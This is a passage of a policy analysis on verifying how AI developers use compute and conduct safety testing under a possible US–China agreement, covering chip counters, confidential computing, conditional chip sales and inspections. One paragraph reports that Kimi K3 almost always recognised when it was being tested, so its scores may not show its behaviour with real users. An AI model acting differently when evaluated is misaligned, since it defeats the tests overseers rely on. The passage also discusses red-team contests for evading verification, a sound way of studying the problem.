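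Counting operations on the chip would make the accounts more reliable. H100s already have counters that engineers use for debugging, but the chips' owners can access them through the firmware. A more secure design puts a separate processor in a sealed case beside the AI chip, where it counts operations and erases its secret keys if anyone breaks in. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. Counting from April 2026, the date of Ansari's paper, they would be in widespread use between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips.

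Confidential computing comes closest to verifying safety work itself. It runs a program in a protected part of the chip that even the chip's owner can't read or alter, and the chip signs a statement of what ran. A developer could use it to prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, without handing over the weights. The evaluator would also need to confirm that the developer later released the same model. That would be easy for open-weight models, because anyone could compare the tested file with the published one. Ansari reports that the technology on H100s could not yet protect a job spread over several chips, which rules out most leading models. Attackers have also repeatedly broken Intel's version for ordinary processors.

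| Method | Maturity | What it could show about safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Ready now | Almost nothing, since tests are too small to notice |
| Recognising training from power or traffic | Ready now with a cooperative owner, unproven against disguise | Almost nothing, since tests look like ordinary use |
| Limits on traffic between groups of chips | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | Nothing |
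| Re-running parts of declared training | Needs research | Whether the developer did its declared safety training |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Nothing |
| Confidential computing | Needs research for this purpose | That a given model took a given test and got a given score |
| On-site inspection | Ready now | Whatever staff and documents reveal |

The maturity ratings are mostly Ansari's. IFP similarly judged in August 2026 that no technology for verifying how others use their compute was mature, and that even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on the problem.

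A proven test score is also of limited use if the test is unreliable. Kimi K3 almost always recognised when Anzen Research was testing it, so even a perfect certificate of its score would not show that it behaved the same way with real users.

### Making access to chips conditional on testing

A government doesn't need special hardware to ask for test results in return for chips. The United States could release each shipment of a licensed order only after the buyer had let outside evaluators test its latest model and had reported any serious incidents. Cloud companies could apply the same terms to rented chips throughout the contract.

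Such a deal would test the claim from the Shanghai conference that American restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with too little compute for safety work. The condition would cost them very little, since basic tests of a model like Kimi K2 take about $11,000 worth of compute. A developer that refused would show that the obstacle was something other than a lack of chips, possibly a fear of giving secrets to a foreign government.

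Graylin and colleagues report that several Chinese participants at the conference, without being asked, supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the IAEA and possibly linked to the UN. Speakers at one session proposed that countries keep their own laws but agree on how to classify and report incidents, and recognise each other's test results. Their model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while they were adversaries.

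People who support a shared testing standard may not support inspections. The IAEA counts nuclear material and sends inspectors into facilities, whereas shared tests require access only to models. The people who spoke to Graylin and colleagues didn't necessarily want foreigners counting chips in Chinese data centres, and they doubted that the United States would keep its side of an agreement. Still, a shared test would be useful without inspections, because evaluators in both countries could run it on open-weight models and compare results.

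Sceptics argue that Beijing gives up little by making such offers, while the concessions it wants in return, such as removing companies from trade blacklists, would give Chinese firms real capability. Graylin agrees with the sceptics about Beijing's motives but thinks an arrangement is worthwhile if it improves on the present and gives each side something new to check. Graylin suggests taking a few companies off the lists on a trial basis, with agreed terms for describing incidents and a set of tests both sides recognise.

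Washington's bargaining position depends on which chips it offers. China's government has been blocking H200s that Washington already approved, so offering more of them would win few concessions. Blackwells would be more attractive, judging by the price that Moonshot allegedly paid to rent them, but they would also help Chinese developers build more capable models sooner. The United States would give up some of its lead in exchange for information about safety. That trade makes sense only if a bad test result would lead the developer to delay or change a model.

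### Verifying an agreed slowdown

By IFP's count, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI models would soon do most AI research themselves and improve faster than people could check them. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called for a slowdown in September, with outside evaluators and an antitrust exemption so that companies could coordinate.

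IFP thinks the government could enforce a slowdown among American companies today through the threat of legal action. That could put those companies at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors. An agreement with China would need verification, which with current technology would mean large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

A limit on the size of training runs would be the simplest rule to verify, but it would miss much of what the letter's signatories feared. Developers such as OpenAI use most of their R&D compute for experiments and other development work, which AI models could increasingly plan and carry out. An AI model that writes code for an AI researcher uses chips in much the same way as one that writes code for a customer, so an inspector would have to see the code to tell them apart.

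IFP proposes having a trusted AI system inspect the private records, report only whether the company kept the agreement, and then erase its memory. Both sides would first have to trust the inspector, which may be as difficult as trusting each other. IFP would also pay teams to find weaknesses in verification methods. Each team would receive a small cluster, sign mock agreements with the others, and could win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP's proposed consortium of government and industry would also build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify.

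Under IFP's proposal, companies that reached an agreed danger level would shift chips and staff from automated research to serving customers or improving safety, rather than stop AI development. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, want stronger measures. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", with chips that stop when they reach a limit on operations or their licence expires. They acknowledge that the hardware isn't ready and that governments may not want it.

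All these schemes also have to deal with undeclared data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s would draw only about 6 megawatts, yet it could perform 10²⁵ operations in about two months. IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for hidden sites with satellite images, infrared sensors and informants. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips from the factory is more reliable, because a developer could spread its work over many small buildings. But it is too late to track chips from the factory if smugglers have already moved them. The difference between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of diverted compute would equip about 260 sites with 5,000 H100s each.

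### Secrecy and enforcement

Developers have commercial reasons to keep inspectors away from their code, data and weights, and governments will be even more protective of military work. The methods that reveal the least about the work being done, such as reading power meters, are also the easiest to fool. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for better technology, so two governments that badly wanted an agreement could start with inspections, although a government that feared espionage more than AI would refuse them.

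Secure chips could reduce the need for access, but China would have to trust hardware from an American company it has already questioned about back doors. Some designers therefore propose making the design of the checking processor open source, so that both countries can examine it. Ansari argues that the processor doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as any tampering leaves a trace. IAEA seals work the same way. A trace would be enough to start an investigation, but a country determined to cheat might accept being caught after it had finished training.

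Regulators also have limited ways to respond to a violation. The EU can fine a company and restrict its model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A supplier can refuse to sell more chips. Remote licensing would go further by slowing a chip to perhaps 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired. Few countries would let a foreign government hold that power over their data centres, and Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones. A group of countries could share control, though nobody has worked out the details.

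### Chinese chips outside American control

Huawei's chips fall outside any scheme that works through Nvidia's products or US licences. ChinaTalk estimates that China has domestic chips equal to 904,000 H100s. Even if developers could run them at only 20% of their peak speed, a twentieth of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months:

10²⁶ ÷ (45,000 × 2 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁷ seconds

Connecting so many chips for one run would be difficult, but Huawei is working on it. At the Shanghai conference it showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 Ascend chips so that they act like one large computer. Graylin and colleagues report that Z.ai has already trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Ascend chips.

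Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia. Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, expects Moonshot to keep training its main models on Blackwells as long as it can get thousands of them, because Nvidia's software is more mature and its chips are faster. The first users of the Atlas 950 will probably be Huawei, telecom companies and state-backed clouds. American conditions on chips, especially chips rented abroad, could therefore still influence companies like Moonshot, but they would have little effect on a state laboratory that used only Chinese hardware.

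Only the Chinese government could bring Chinese-made chips into an agreement. Its proposed export rule for AI models would give it a starting point, because the rule uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as California and New York. Chinese officials would need their own way to learn from developers how many operations they used to train a model, and could in principle share that figure with other countries.

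The United States may not have long to use its influence. Graylin cites projections from Congress that China will make a chip equal to the H200 in 2028. Under Ansari's timetable, tamper-resistant meters would not be in widespread use until late 2031 at the earliest. An agreement reached before then would have to rely on inspections, company records and tests of the models.
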